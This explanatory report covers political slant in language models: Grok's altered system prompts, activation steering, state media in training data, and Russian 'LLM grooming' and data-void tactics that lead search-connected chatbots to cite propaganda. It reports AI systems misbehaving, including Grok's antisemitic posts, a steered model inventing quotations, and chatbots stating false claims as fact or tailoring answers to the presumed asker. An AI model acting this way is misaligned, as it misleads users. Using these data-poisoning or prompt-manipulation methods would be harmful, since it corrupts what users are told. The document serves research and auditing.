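A system prompt changes a model's answers without any training. Anthropic reports that its prompt can make a "substantial difference" to Claude's even-handedness but is not foolproof. Users also saw less slant when the Dartmouth and Stanford researchers told models to be neutral. But such instructions may also make answers less helpful. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* tested Anthropic's published instructions on Claude models and found that the models framed opposed subjects more consistently, but helpfulness fell by about as much as consistency rose.

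xAI's changes to Grok in 2025 amount to an uncontrolled experiment. On May 14, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said that someone had altered the bot's system prompt without authorisation so that it would give a particular answer on a political topic. The company then began to publish Grok's prompts.

On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update that had been active for 16 hours and said the underlying language model was not at fault. The update had restored old instructions, including not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the post Grok was answering. As a result, Grok picked up extremist views from the users it replied to.

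Musk also intervened over individual answers. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a user who asked Grok that July what the biggest threat to Western civilisation was. Grok answered misinformation and disinformation. Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised a fix, and the next day's version answered low birth rates.

The New York Times later asked the May and July versions of Grok the same political questions. According to Brookings, the July answers were further to the right on more than half of the questions, particularly those about government and the economy. This comparison is better evidence than users' complaints, but it doesn't show what caused the shift. Brookings thinks fine-tuning is the most likely cause but cites no statement from xAI, and a new system prompt could have changed the answers just as quickly.

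The shift was also uneven. Brookings' own test, in late 2025, placed Grok well to the right of its earlier Political Compass position, yet Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) had several judges classify free-form answers. They rated 13.4% of Grok's answers conservative, the highest share of any model, and 20.4% liberal. Its net liberal lean of 7 percentage points was almost the same as the 6.3 points for the original GPT answers, but Grok took sides more often. It leaned conservative on war and surveillance, and liberal on criminal justice and economic systems.

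More recent versions of Grok show the same mixture. Grok 4.3 leaned left overall in The Washington Post's test, while Grok 4.7 nearly always picked the Republican in Convovo's. Grok 4 had scored 96% for even-handedness in Anthropic's test. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* ran the same prompts with a different grader, and Grok 4.3 scored 53%, far below the other models. The change of grader makes the exact drop uncertain, but the new grader gave GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 90% or more.

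The Decoder suspects a deliberate intervention on at least some subjects, because Grok's answer on transgender rights in The Washington Post's test matched Musk's public position. Such an intervention would explain why Grok is far to the right on a few issues and ordinary on others. The site also suggests that Grok keeps its left-leaning answers because xAI trained it on the same data as its competitors, or on their output.

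### Chatbots built for conservatives

Gab set out to make its model, Arya, conservative, and whether it succeeded depends on the test. In Brookings' questionnaires, Arya was the most conservative of seven chatbots on both scales of the Political Compass, and Pew's quiz placed it in the furthest-right group. It rated Democrats 20 out of 100 and Republicans 70. Yet Arya leaned clearly left in The Washington Post's test the following year.

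Gab may have changed the model between the two tests, or the newspaper's instructions may have displaced Gab's own. Gab's training may also have taught Arya to pick conservative options without changing the arguments it writes. When Brookings asked each question three times, Arya's responses differed on 42.5% of the questions. It sometimes garbled the options, writing "agreeStrongly" for "Strongly agree". Arya is at best a partial success, since its conservatism did not carry over from quizzes to short written answers.

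Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, took a different approach with Truth Search, a chatbot that runs on the AI search service Perplexity. Brookings found little sign of conservative fine-tuning. The chatbot cited only a handful of conservative outlets, and the articles often had little to do with the question. Its answers were still left of centre on both quizzes. Changing a chatbot's sources evidently doesn't change its opinions, at least when the sources are barely relevant to the question.

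### Pushing on a political direction inside a model

Researchers can also intervene while a model generates text. At every step, each layer of the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, recorded these activations as Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model, processed 190,491 tweets by members of Congress.

For each layer, Tam used a formula that multiplies every number in the list by a weight and adds up the results, and fitted the weights so that Republican tweets scored high and Democratic tweets scored low. Together the weights define a direction, as coordinates can on a map. At layer 18 of 32, a randomly chosen Republican tweet outscored a randomly chosen Democratic one 94.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

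To steer the model, a researcher adds a multiple of this direction to the activations as each new word is written:

new activations = old activations + *α* × direction

A positive *α* pushes towards the Republican side and a negative one towards the Democratic side. The model's training stays as it was.

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, measured how well such pushes work. They derived their directions from US lawmakers' voting records and had three older models write 1,134 short essays on nine issues, with pushes ranging from −30 to +30. GPT-4o rated the essays' slant. In an earlier check, its ratings had closely matched those of ten people from across the political spectrum. The push accounted for 37% of the variation in slant for Llama 2 (a correlation of 0.61) and about 16% for the other two models (correlations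 of about 0.4). Stronger pushes made the text incoherent. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a similar method works in several other languages.

Steering had side effects. Tam asked Llama to complete 150 phrases. When pushed to the right, it completed "Medicare for All would" with a quotation that it attributed to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman, and that included an invented estimate of the tax increase. The people it quoted were real and usually on the political side it was pushed toward, but Tam could not trace the statements. Some pushes also failed to produce the intended slant. When pushed to the left on enlarging the Supreme Court, Llama produced a warning against the idea and attributed it to Barack Obama.

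Deleting the direction did not make the model neutral either. Its description of Bernie Sanders became a plain biography, but the model called Medicare for All "a step back for patient care" and repealing Obamacare a public health crisis. Partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or later layers may restore what the researcher removed.

A model's position along a political direction inside it can be measured without a questionnaire, but may not be a reliable measure of bias. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) measured this position for Llama on 84 prompts. The post-trained version wrote balanced answers, yet its average score was 0.169 on the Republican side, about twice the average of 0.080 for Republican politicians' own tweets.

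Tam traces most of the score to a constant, 0.114, that comes from the collection of tweets and is the same for every prompt. Much of the rest comes from a feature that responds to numbered lists and formal citations, a style that was more common in Republican tweets. The explanation is incomplete, because a constant that reflected the average tweet should fall between the two parties' averages, and 0.114 is above both. Even so, the zero point depends on the texts used to find the direction, and the score mixes politics with style. Such a direction could help a developer notice that a model has changed, but not determine where neutral is.

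### Why most models lean left

Training text has the broadest support of the usual explanations. It accounts for the similar leans of rival companies' models, and for the lean that Ceron and colleagues found before any post-training. Feng and colleagues' experiment shows that text can shift a model's political lean. Nobody has yet trained one large model from scratch on the usual text and another on a politically balanced version of it. Comparing the two would show how much of the lean comes from the text.

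The people involved in post-training and the examples it uses probably add to the slant. Olmo 3's post-training data was the most lopsided in the study. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* also cites 2024 research by Potter and colleagues, who found that 18 models preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and more strongly after post-training. But post-training can also make free-form answers more balanced. Before post-training, Llama continued "Abortion access in America should be" with "a right, not a privilege"; afterwards, it listed arguments on both sides. So a model may learn to avoid taking sides and still lean further left when a test makes it choose.

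A third possibility is that developers train models to act as a helpful, considerate professional, and that people who write like that tend to be left of centre. The human resources experiment makes this plausible, since training on fifty workplace answers was enough to shift GPT-4.1's slant. But those answers also explained individual complaints in terms of social structures, so their content may have mattered more than their tone. A fair test would train a model on equally polite answers with no social content.

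The evidence that deference to experts explains the slant is weaker. Fulay and colleagues found that training for truth produced only a small lean, which was not concentrated on scientific subjects.

Training against bigotry would explain some answers well. When asked to attack Christianity, GPT-5.5 listed ten kinds of harm, but it declined to make a "blanket attack" on Islam and offered a narrower critique. Training a model to protect minorities from prejudice might produce this difference, but it doesn't as easily explain why the models in Ceron and colleagues' study also favoured a larger welfare state. The fine-tuning experiments suggest one possible explanation, because training a model on one political subject can change its answers on others. No one has tested whether this happened in the training of commercial chatbots.

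### Moving a model and centring it

Centring a model is harder than moving it left or right, because researchers must also decide where the centre is. Graham and colleagues trained a third version of GPT-4.1 on economics answers that they had designed to be balanced, and it ended up to the right of the original. The measured shift would be the same whether the original leaned left and the training brought it closer to the centre, or the "balanced" answers contained free-market assumptions and introduced a new slant.

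Telling models to answer as centrists did little to change their leanings on the Political Compass. *Navigating the digital spectrum* suggests that the models treat their default positions as the centre.

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* describes the most deliberate attempt to centre a model. The researchers trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B on about 1,000 prompts. Half rewarded direct, substantial help. For the other half, a grader compared each answer with a left-wing and a right-wing example and multiplied two scores:

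reward = balance × helpfulness

Multiplying the balance and helpfulness scores prevents a model from earning reward by refusing to answer. A refusal may be perfectly balanced, but its helpfulness is zero, so its reward is also zero. If the scores had been added, a refusal would still have received credit for balance.

Qwen's score on Anthropic's paired prompts rose from 82% to 98%, higher than any leading model in the comparison. On the researchers' own test, in which GPT-5.5 checked for loaded wording and uneven scepticism, consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5%. The model learned to help both sides almost equally, but its framing was still often uneven. The test used single messages, mainly about American and other Western disputes.

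Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the left-wing and right-wing examples, and the researchers acknowledge that Qwen would inherit any asymmetry between them. They also note that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily what most people would agree on, and suggest aiming instead for the views of a citizens' assembly, a randomly selected group that deliberates before recommending policy. An existing method simulates such an assembly with language models, which would be cheaper than convening real citizens, but any slant in how the models simulate the public would become part of the new centre.

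## State media in training data

Governments write some of the text that language models learn from. China's Publicity Department, the Communist Party body that oversees the press, sends scripted articles to newspapers, which print them among their other news. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, Nature, May 2026) argues that such text already affects American chatbots, although the Chinese government has no authority over the companies that make them. The researchers base this claim on six studies and accept, in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, that no single study could prove it.

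### From scripted news to chatbot answers

Waight and colleagues first searched CulturaX, a public training dataset built from archived web pages, for text that overlapped with two sets of state-coordinated media: 530,694 newspaper articles they had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They scored each pair of documents from 0 to 1 based on their overlap in five-word sequences, and counted a score of 0.2 or more as a match. Human readers generally suspected copying in the matched pairs.

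About 3.1 million (1.64%) of the collection's 189 million Chinese documents matched. The share was higher among documents that named political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword. For documents about football and the weather, it was close to the overall rate.

The researchers found 41 times as many matches as documents from Chinese Wikipedia, but they had counted copies of state text anywhere on the web and only the pages on Wikipedia's own site. When they searched for copied text from both, they found 12 times as many matches for state text. Only 12% of the state text matches came from known government or news sites, so most of the scripted language had spread to other pages.

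CulturaX is public, but OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose their training data. To find out whether commercial models had seen the same material, Waight and colleagues chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of state-coordinated media and gave five models the first half of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the others, which suggests that the models weren't just guessing the endings because official Chinese prose is formulaic.

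The presence of state media in training data does not prove that it influences a model's answers. Waight and colleagues tested for this by continuing the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, a Meta model originally trained on very little Chinese. They trained one version on scripted news, another on unscripted news from state-controlled media with similar topics and dates, and a third on general Chinese web text that excluded both. All versions then received the same training in English to answer questions. GPT-4o compared their answers to 144 political questions about China with those of a version given no extra Chinese text.

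After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer in Chinese was the more favourable to the government almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. This figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much. One question from the end of the experiment gives a sense of the size:

| Text added to Llama 2 (64,000 documents) | Answer to "Is China an autocracy?" |
|---|---|
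| None | Yes, with power concentrated in the central government |
| General Chinese web text | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| Unscripted state-controlled news | No, a socialist state with a hybrid system |
| Scripted news | No, a democratic country that reflects "people's democracy" |

This experiment provides the causal evidence for the argument, because the researchers varied only the training text. It probably exaggerates the effect in commercial models. Llama was trained on the scripted articles last, and later text tends to influence a model more, whereas commercial models are trained on such articles mixed in with everything else. General web text also made Llama more favourable to the government, though less so. Some of the slant in Chinese-language answers may therefore come from what ordinary people write in Chinese, or from censors' removal of criticism.

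The shift was largest in Chinese and in languages that share characters with it, such as Japanese. If commercial models had learned from similar text, they should also describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers in the two languages, which had been translated so that the assistants could not tell them apart. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with 52.8% on questions about other subjects, which is close to chance.

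Language models then judged a larger set of answers. The Chinese-language answer was more favourable in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. Lim and Röttger found a similar difference between languages in writing tasks.

Researchers' questions may differ from what people ask, so Waight and colleagues repeated the comparison with questions that real users had asked about Xi or the party in ChatGPT conversations and on two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The difference remained. In the ChatGPT conversations, half of the political requests in Chinese were for text such as school essays or work documents, so a slanted answer could easily end up in something other people read.

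These comparisons show that changing the language changes the answer, but not that state media are the reason. A model may infer that someone writing in Chinese lives in China and adapt its answer to that person's likely beliefs, much as models adapted to conservative askers in Törnberg and Schimmel's questionnaires.

In the sixth study, Waight and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere, in 37 countries that included Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Norway. Each is home to at least 70% of the speakers of its national language, so its media should supply much of the text in that language. The researchers asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. The lower a country ranked for press freedom, the more often the models answered more favourably in its language than in English. For the countries with the freest press, answers in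 the two languages were about equally favourable, or those in the national language were slightly more critical.

This result is correlational, and countries with little press freedom differ from Norway in many other ways. The researchers ruled out one explanation, that some languages produce more positive text on every subject, because the pattern disappeared when they asked about the United States or China instead of the speakers' own country. The pattern remained when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison. It is harder to rule out that models adapt to the presumed user, since a model might answer as though people in Turkmenistan support their government or are afraid to criticise it.

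Together, the six studies suggest state media is a likely cause of the slant, but they can't show how much it contributes compared with these other causes. Waight and colleagues describe the influence so far as "indirect and unintentional". China's government scripts the news to influence readers, and developers collect it because it is plentiful and free, while many independent newspapers charge for access or block AI companies. The researchers expect governments to start trying to influence models deliberately. Critics already accuse the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, of doing so.

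### Reruns on newer models

The models in the paper's commercial audits were at least two years old by the time it appeared. Waight and colleagues therefore repeated the audits on models that were current in spring 2026 and published the results on a companion website, *Model Audit*. It covers nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, and a panel of six language models judged the answers. All nine audited models answered more favourably about Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

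Unlike the original study, the rerun excludes any question that a model refused in either language. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 23.8% of the questions and DeepSeek V4 Pro 22.5%, so their results cover fewer questions than the other models' results.

According to Good Authority, the 37-country pattern also persisted in GPT-5.5, whose answers in the national language favoured those in power more in countries with less media freedom. *Cross-National Audit* reports that GPT-5.5 refused only 2.5% of these questions, so excluding refusals is unlikely to explain its result. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of them.

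*Memorization Evidence* reports that newer and larger models complete more of the state-coordinated phrases. Part of that increase may come from changes to the test. The newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to four times as much as the older ones. The new scoring method counts a match anywhere in the output, so longer outputs had more chances to match. Comparing state phrases with ordinary phrases within the same model avoids this problem, and models still completed the state phrases more often.

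The difference between languages can also understate a model's slant. DeepSeek V4 Pro showed only a small difference because its English answers already favoured the Chinese government. It described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy" in English too. A model that repeated the official position word for word in both languages would show no slant by this measure.

*Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares different models' answers to the same question in the same language. It turns the judges' choices into a strength score for each model, using a formula that statisticians also use to rank chess players:

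probability that A's answer is more favourable than B's = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the two models' strengths. DeepSeek V4 Pro's strength on questions about China was about 40 times the average, so against a model of average strength, its answer would be the more favourable about 40 times out of 41. Like other rankings of models, this one does not show which model is closest to neutral.

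### State media from 136 countries

For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million state media articles in 114 languages from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two public collections of training data. They counted both independent public broadcasters such as the BBC and outlets like Russia's RT as state media. They classified the outlets as "independent" or "controlled" using ratings from State Media Monitor, a database that assesses each outlet's funding, ownership and editorial control.

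Among English state media pages, the share from controlled outlets rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. The share jumped in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled. It jumped again from late 2024, when the number of pages from independent outlets fell to a fraction of its earlier level because publishers had opted out of the web crawlers that collect text.

The 93% is a share of a small total. All state media made up 0.36% of English pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying the shares puts controlled outlets at about 0.14% in 2013 and 0.18% in 2025. Their share grew slightly, while the independent broadcasters that might have balanced them largely disappeared from the collection. Li and colleagues say a share of news pages would be a better measure than a share of all pages, but they did not calculate one.

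State media supply a much larger share of web pages in languages with little text online, including 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen and 7.8% in Belarusian. The share in Norwegian Nynorsk is 7.7%, but all of it comes from independent public broadcasters, so a high share doesn't always mean government control. In Uyghur, government-controlled outlets account for 58.5% of the state media pages, or about a tenth of all web pages in the language.

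For Chinese, the share is 0.2%, compared with the 1.64% that Waight and colleagues found. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues included copied text wherever it appeared. Counting by website therefore probably misses most of the scripted text.

Some governments also write much more for foreign readers than others do. Li and colleagues compared 215,984 English articles from Russian-controlled outlets with 4,066 from Ukrainian-controlled ones. The Russian outlets wrote that Crimea "rejoined" Russia, while the Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia annexed it. A model that learned the more common wording would pick up the Russian version.

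The researchers also tested what happens when a model reads state media just before it answers. They asked four older models, including GPT-4o, which country each of 251 disputed territories belonged to. When the question was in a claimant country's language and the models read only articles from that country, their answers moved towards its claim. Articles in English, written for foreigners, had the strongest effect. Giving the models articles from all the claimants made their answers more consistent across languages but reduced their agreement with Wikipedia, the researchers' standard of accuracy.

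### Direct control of Chinese developers

State media can influence any developer's models through training text. China's government also has direct power over Chinese developers, whose chatbots must uphold "core socialist values". Several evaluations suggest that this power affects answers about Chinese politics much more than state media in training text does. When Waight and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, R1 gave the more pro-China answer to 99% of their questions, in both English and Chinese.

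CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI models, also found a clear difference. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek V3.1 followed the party's talking points in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2% to 3% for the American models.

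CAISI is not a neutral judge. Its announcement quotes the US commerce secretary as saying that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Its test also checks only for the Chinese party's narratives, so a model that repeated American official claims would do well on it. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found agreement with about 26% of the party's talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. It used an expanded set of questions, so these results can't be compared with the first DeepSeek scores. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, covers only capability and cost, although Waight and colleagues found this model the most favourable to China's government.

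Academic tests help separate the developer's control from the influence of training text. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared DeepSeek-R1 with mostly Western models on 100 sensitive questions about China and 100 about the United States. R1 differed significantly from the others only on the China questions. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on Taiwan's sovereignty, and all six Chinese models failed. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0 out of 10 in both languages. Its reasoning included the sentence "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle", which resembles an instruction learned in post-training more than an opinion learned from newspapers.

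Refusals are another likely sign of direct control, since training on state newspapers would teach a model to repeat them rather than decline to answer. CEIAS cites a 2026 study in PNAS Nexus in which Chinese models refused 30% to 60% of 145 politically sensitive questions and Western models at most 3%. But a model can also refuse without a government instructing its developer. In the Oversight Board's test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro often declined to criticise the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* that Gemini's reasoning nearly always cited criminal law or laws against insulting the monarch.

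How slanted a Chinese model appears depends heavily on the questions it is asked. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found propaganda in only one of R1's 1,200 English answers, but more often in its Chinese answers. The questions covered culture and travel as well as geopolitics, so the Chinese Communist Party's position was relevant to fewer of them than in a test about Taiwan.

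It is also unclear how much of the slant is built into the model itself. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* found that the copy of DeepSeek-R1 hosted by Amazon's cloud service did not differ from the Western models on China, which suggests that part of the effect came from DeepSeek's own service. TechRepublic, however, reports that the censorship appears to be part of the model and remains when users run it on their own machines. The censorship may not carry over to other models. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs. A model distilled from it, or trained on its output, answered that the evidence shows the camps existed.

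Chinese models also differ from one another. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, Ozerov (2026) asked GLM-5.3 Flash whether China violates human rights, and the model began its answer with "Yes" and cited United Nations documentation. Ozerov states that the paper judges what counts as a positive description of the Chinese government from a "Western liberal-democratic perspective".

### Filtering propaganda out

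If state media in the training text slant a model, a developer could remove them. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tilde, a Latvian company, tried to remove Russian propaganda from its training data. The company trained a model for 34 European languages on web collections that included CulturaX and FineWeb-2.

The developers first excluded blacklisted websites, such as those banned by Latvia's media regulator. They still found anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material in the remaining text, which is consistent with most state text circulating on other sites. They then used a program to sort the Russian documents into 200 clusters by vocabulary, and deleted the clusters whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects. This removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

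The filter selects by subject, not by accuracy or source. An article that blames Ukraine for the war uses many of the same words as one from Meduza, an independent Russian news site based in Latvia, so the filter would probably delete both. The model would then be trained on less Russian text that argues against the Kremlin. Bergmanis and colleagues tested the model's grammar, comprehension and knowledge, but those tests don't measure whether its political answers improved.

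Choosing what to remove is also a political decision. Tilde applied the topic filter only to Russian, although Li and colleagues found that state media supply 7% of Latin-script Serbian web pages, almost all of them from controlled outlets. Tilde, a Latvian company, has good reason to worry most about Russia, but a Serbian opposition journalist might choose differently. The word "propaganda" is also contested, and Waight and colleagues avoid it because people use it as a "political cudgel" against media they oppose.

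A third-party list of controlled outlets would not remove the problem. In 2025, State Media Monitor moved the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to controlled. A developer who filtered by the list would have kept Voice of America's entire archive in 2024 and deleted it a year later, including articles written while the agency was still listed as independent.

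Leaving the text unfiltered isn't neutral either, because governments have already influenced it by publishing some things and censoring others. A developer could avoid judging content by limiting how often any passage may recur, whoever wrote it. That would reduce the weight of scripted news, but simply removing duplicates is not enough, since 3.1 million matches remained in CulturaX after that step. A limit also wouldn't restore articles that censors kept from being published.

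## Propaganda reached through web search

A chatbot that searches the web can find text within hours of a government publishing it, while a model can't be trained on that text until developers collect it and train a new version. Researchers who follow Russian influence operations therefore worry about websites that publish enormous amounts of text but have almost no human readers.

### The Pravda network

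The best known of these sites belong to the Pravda ("truth" in Russian) network. They republish material from Russian state media, pro-Kremlin influencers and Russian officials, and do no reporting of their own, according to NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). The network began in April 2022 and had about 150 sites by early 2025. About 70 were for European readers, in languages including Czech, Finnish and Irish, and about 40 looked like Russian-language news sites for Ukrainian cities and regions. Others covered a theme, such as NATO or Donald Trump. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) gives a later count of about 182 domains across 74 countries. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, traced the network to a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

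The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the sites publish about 10,000 articles a day. Yet the network's main English site had 955 visitors a month, compared with 14.4 million for the state broadcaster RT. The nonprofit suggested that the articles are meant for machines. It used the term "LLM grooming" for publishing material in bulk so that language models absorb it in training or find it by web search. NewsGuard quotes John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, who told a conference there in January 2025 that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI".

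This is weak evidence of the network's purpose. Software can copy and translate articles for very little money, so a site may have few readers simply because it failed to attract them. The network started seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its founders probably didn't have chatbots in mind, although their aims may have changed since. NewsGuard does not show that Dougan runs the network.

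Pravda's articles can also reach models through Wikipedia, which is used as training text and which chatbots often consult. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network on Wikipedia, almost four-fifths of them on Russian and Ukrainian pages.

### How a chatbot comes to cite such a site

When a user asks about a recent event, a search-connected chatbot turns the question into search terms and sends them to a search engine, which returns a ranked list of pages. The chatbot reads some of them and writes an answer, usually with links. Anyone who can get a page into that list can influence the answer without changing the model. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller (2026) counts more than 50 companies that sell this service to businesses under the name generative engine optimisation.

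It is hard for propaganda to get into search results on why Russia invaded Ukraine, because thousands of news reports and reference works compete for a place. It is much easier in a data void, a subject on which few reliable sources exist. *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), by the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a nonprofit that assesses news sites, gives the example of Volnoye, a Ukrainian village that Russia's defence ministry claimed to have captured. GDI says Russia had not taken the village. Russian state-aligned sites carried the claim, and mainstream news organisations had no event to report. GDI asked a Mistral model about it eight times. In one answer the model found no evidence of a capture, but in another it stated as fact that Russia had taken the village.

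A propagandist can create a void in search results by inventing a story. Lawfare describes how a Russian operation called Storm-1516 spread false corruption stories about Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. The stories named luxury properties he had supposedly bought, such as a hotel and casino in Cyprus. Reliable outlets don't write about purchases that never happened, so a search for Zelensky and the hotel's name will mostly find the false story until fact-checkers respond.

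### Eight audits compared

In March 2025, NewsGuard reported that ten chatbots had repeated Pravda's false claims in 33% of their answers, which is the most widely quoted figure. The following month, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested four chatbots with five of NewsGuard's prompts and eight others, and found that only 5% of answers supported a false claim.

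Later audits disagree just as widely. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) counts citations of Russian state sources for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation. *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (Nilsson-Julien, 2026) reports a test in which the British think tank Demos used claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights group founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenaries. An audit by NPR and NewsGuard used falsehoods from three countries. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) is a study of the Latvian election for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. The largest audit is *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026), by two Princeton researchers, in the Proceedings of the National Academy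 of Sciences.

| Audit | Questions | Models and languages | What the audit counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 15 false claims, each in a neutral, a leading and a malicious version | 10 chatbots; English | Repeating the claim, even with a caveat | 33% of 450 answers |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 questions, most about obscure claims | 4 chatbots; English | Confirming the claim; separately, linking to Pravda | 5% and 8% of 416 answers |
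| Maristany de las Casas for ISD, October 2025 | 15 questions on the war, from neutral to malicious | 4 chatbots; English, French, German, Italian, Spanish | Citing a Russian state-attributed source | 18% of 300 answers |
| Miller and others for Demos, July 2026 | 50 claims from one sanctioned group | 5 models; English, French, German | Endorsing the claims or treating them as a legitimate side of a debate | 16.6% of 3,000 answers |
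| NPR, July 2026 | 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods, in neutral and leading versions | 6 chatbots; English | Anything short of a clear debunking | About 25% of 180 answers |
| GDI, October 2026 | Subjects chosen as data voids | Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large; English | Repeating a contested or false claim, even with a caveat | 70% and 71% of 128 answers each |
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, November 2026 | The Latvian election | 4 search assistants; Russian, English, Latvian | Citing a source that a hostile state owns or influences | 34.6% in Russian, 9.8% in English, 4.0% in Latvian (18,263 answers in all) |
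| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 questions generated from propaganda and from news | 5 leading models | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% on propaganda themes, fewer on ordinary questions (almost 90,000 answers in all) |

### Why the figures differ

Much of the variation comes from what the auditors counted. Suppose a chatbot writes that Russia's defence ministry claims to hold Volnoye but that nobody has confirmed it. NewsGuard and GDI would count that as repeating the claim, while Alyukov and colleagues would not count it as support. GDI also reports that Claude presented the claims as true in 28% of the answers that repeated them, and Mistral's model in 48%. Since the two models repeated claims in 70% and 71% of their answers, Claude stated a contested claim as fact in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral's model in about 34%. These rates are still high, but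 well below seven in ten.

An answer can cite a propaganda site without endorsing its claims. Of the 34 answers in which Alyukov and colleagues found a Pravda link, only four used it to support a false claim. Most of the others warned that the claim was unverified or came from a disinformation outlet, though about a third of them presented Pravda as one side of "conflicting reports". This is also a failure, because it treats a site that copies propaganda as if it did its own reporting. In Latvia, the answers that cited hostile-state sources were generally factual, but they rarely told readers who owned the source.

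Chatbots cited Russian state sources more often when the questions were leading. In ISD's tests, these sources appeared in 11% of answers to neutral questions, such as what the main obstacles to peace were, and in 18% of answers to questions that assumed a pro-Russian view. The rate was 24% for malicious questions, which demanded material to support a fixed conclusion. One example asked on behalf of a journalist for sources about Ukrainian refugees plotting terrorist attacks. A chatbot that answers such a request with an RT article has partly done what the user wanted.

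The choice of subject matters even more. GDI designed its test around data voids, and Demos took its claims from a single propaganda outlet, including a lurid one that Ukraine was putting soldiers' corpses into meat products. These tests show how models behave under stress, but they do not represent what people usually ask. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), Greene and Shapiro generated questions from news reports as well as propaganda, which better approximates ordinary use. They found less agreement with the Kremlin on the questions drawn from news. In their abstract, they criticize earlier audits for having few questions, not explaining how they chose them, and neglecting the randomness of models' answers. The criticism is fair, but a larger sample does not by itself show which questions people ask or whether a fully automated audit judges every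 answer correctly.

The Latvian figures range from 4.0% to 34.6% within one study because of the language in which questions were asked. ISD found little difference among five languages, but all five were western European. The gap appears when people ask in Russian, and not only in Latvia. Assistants cited hostile-state sources in 20.9% of Russian-language answers about Sweden's 2026 election. The language of the question can also affect how answers are worded. A test in the Kyiv Independent found DeepSeek accurate about the war in English and Ukrainian, while 29% of its Russian answers used Kremlin terms such as "special military operation". Audits that only count false claims can miss this. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) reports that models that look neutral on standard tests can still frame the war in consistently one-sided ways.

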